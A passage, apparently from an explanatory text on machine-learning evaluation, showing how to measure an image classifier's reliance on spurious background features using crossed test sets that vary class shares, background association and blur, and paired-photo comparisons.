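Comparing two rows in the same column shows the effect of class shares or blur, but doesn't measure the model's reliance on the spurious feature. Raising the share of cows adds 2.1 points because cows are easier for this model, and blurring subtracts 14.

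Comparing values across a row isolates reliance, because only the association changes while the class shares and the image condition stay the same. Dividing the 24-point difference by the 80-point change in association gives the model's r, 0.3. For the shape-only model, the difference is zero in every row.

If the difference varies between rows, the factors interact. Suppose the model relies on the background for half the photographs once they are blurred. With equal classes, its accuracy on the usual backgrounds rises from 79.5% to 82.5%, but the difference grows from 24 to 40 points. Researchers who blurred the photographs without also changing the association would see only the rise in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

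The design needs fewer photographs than eight separate test sets would. Each animal appears on grass and on sand, in sharp and blurred images. The evaluator measures accuracy for each of the eight combinations of animal, background and image condition, then calculates accuracy on each test set as a weighted average of these results. Changing the class shares requires no new images because, as with the disease rates of two hospitals, the shares don't affect accuracy within a class if its images stay the same.

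Because the same animals appear throughout, the evaluator can also compare the two versions of each photograph directly. Reliance is then the share of animals whose predicted label changes between grass and sand, minus the share whose predicted label changes between two fields of grass. This measure works even if gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. Comparing the probabilities in the same way would also detect reliance in the 0.8/0.2 model, whose predicted labels never change.
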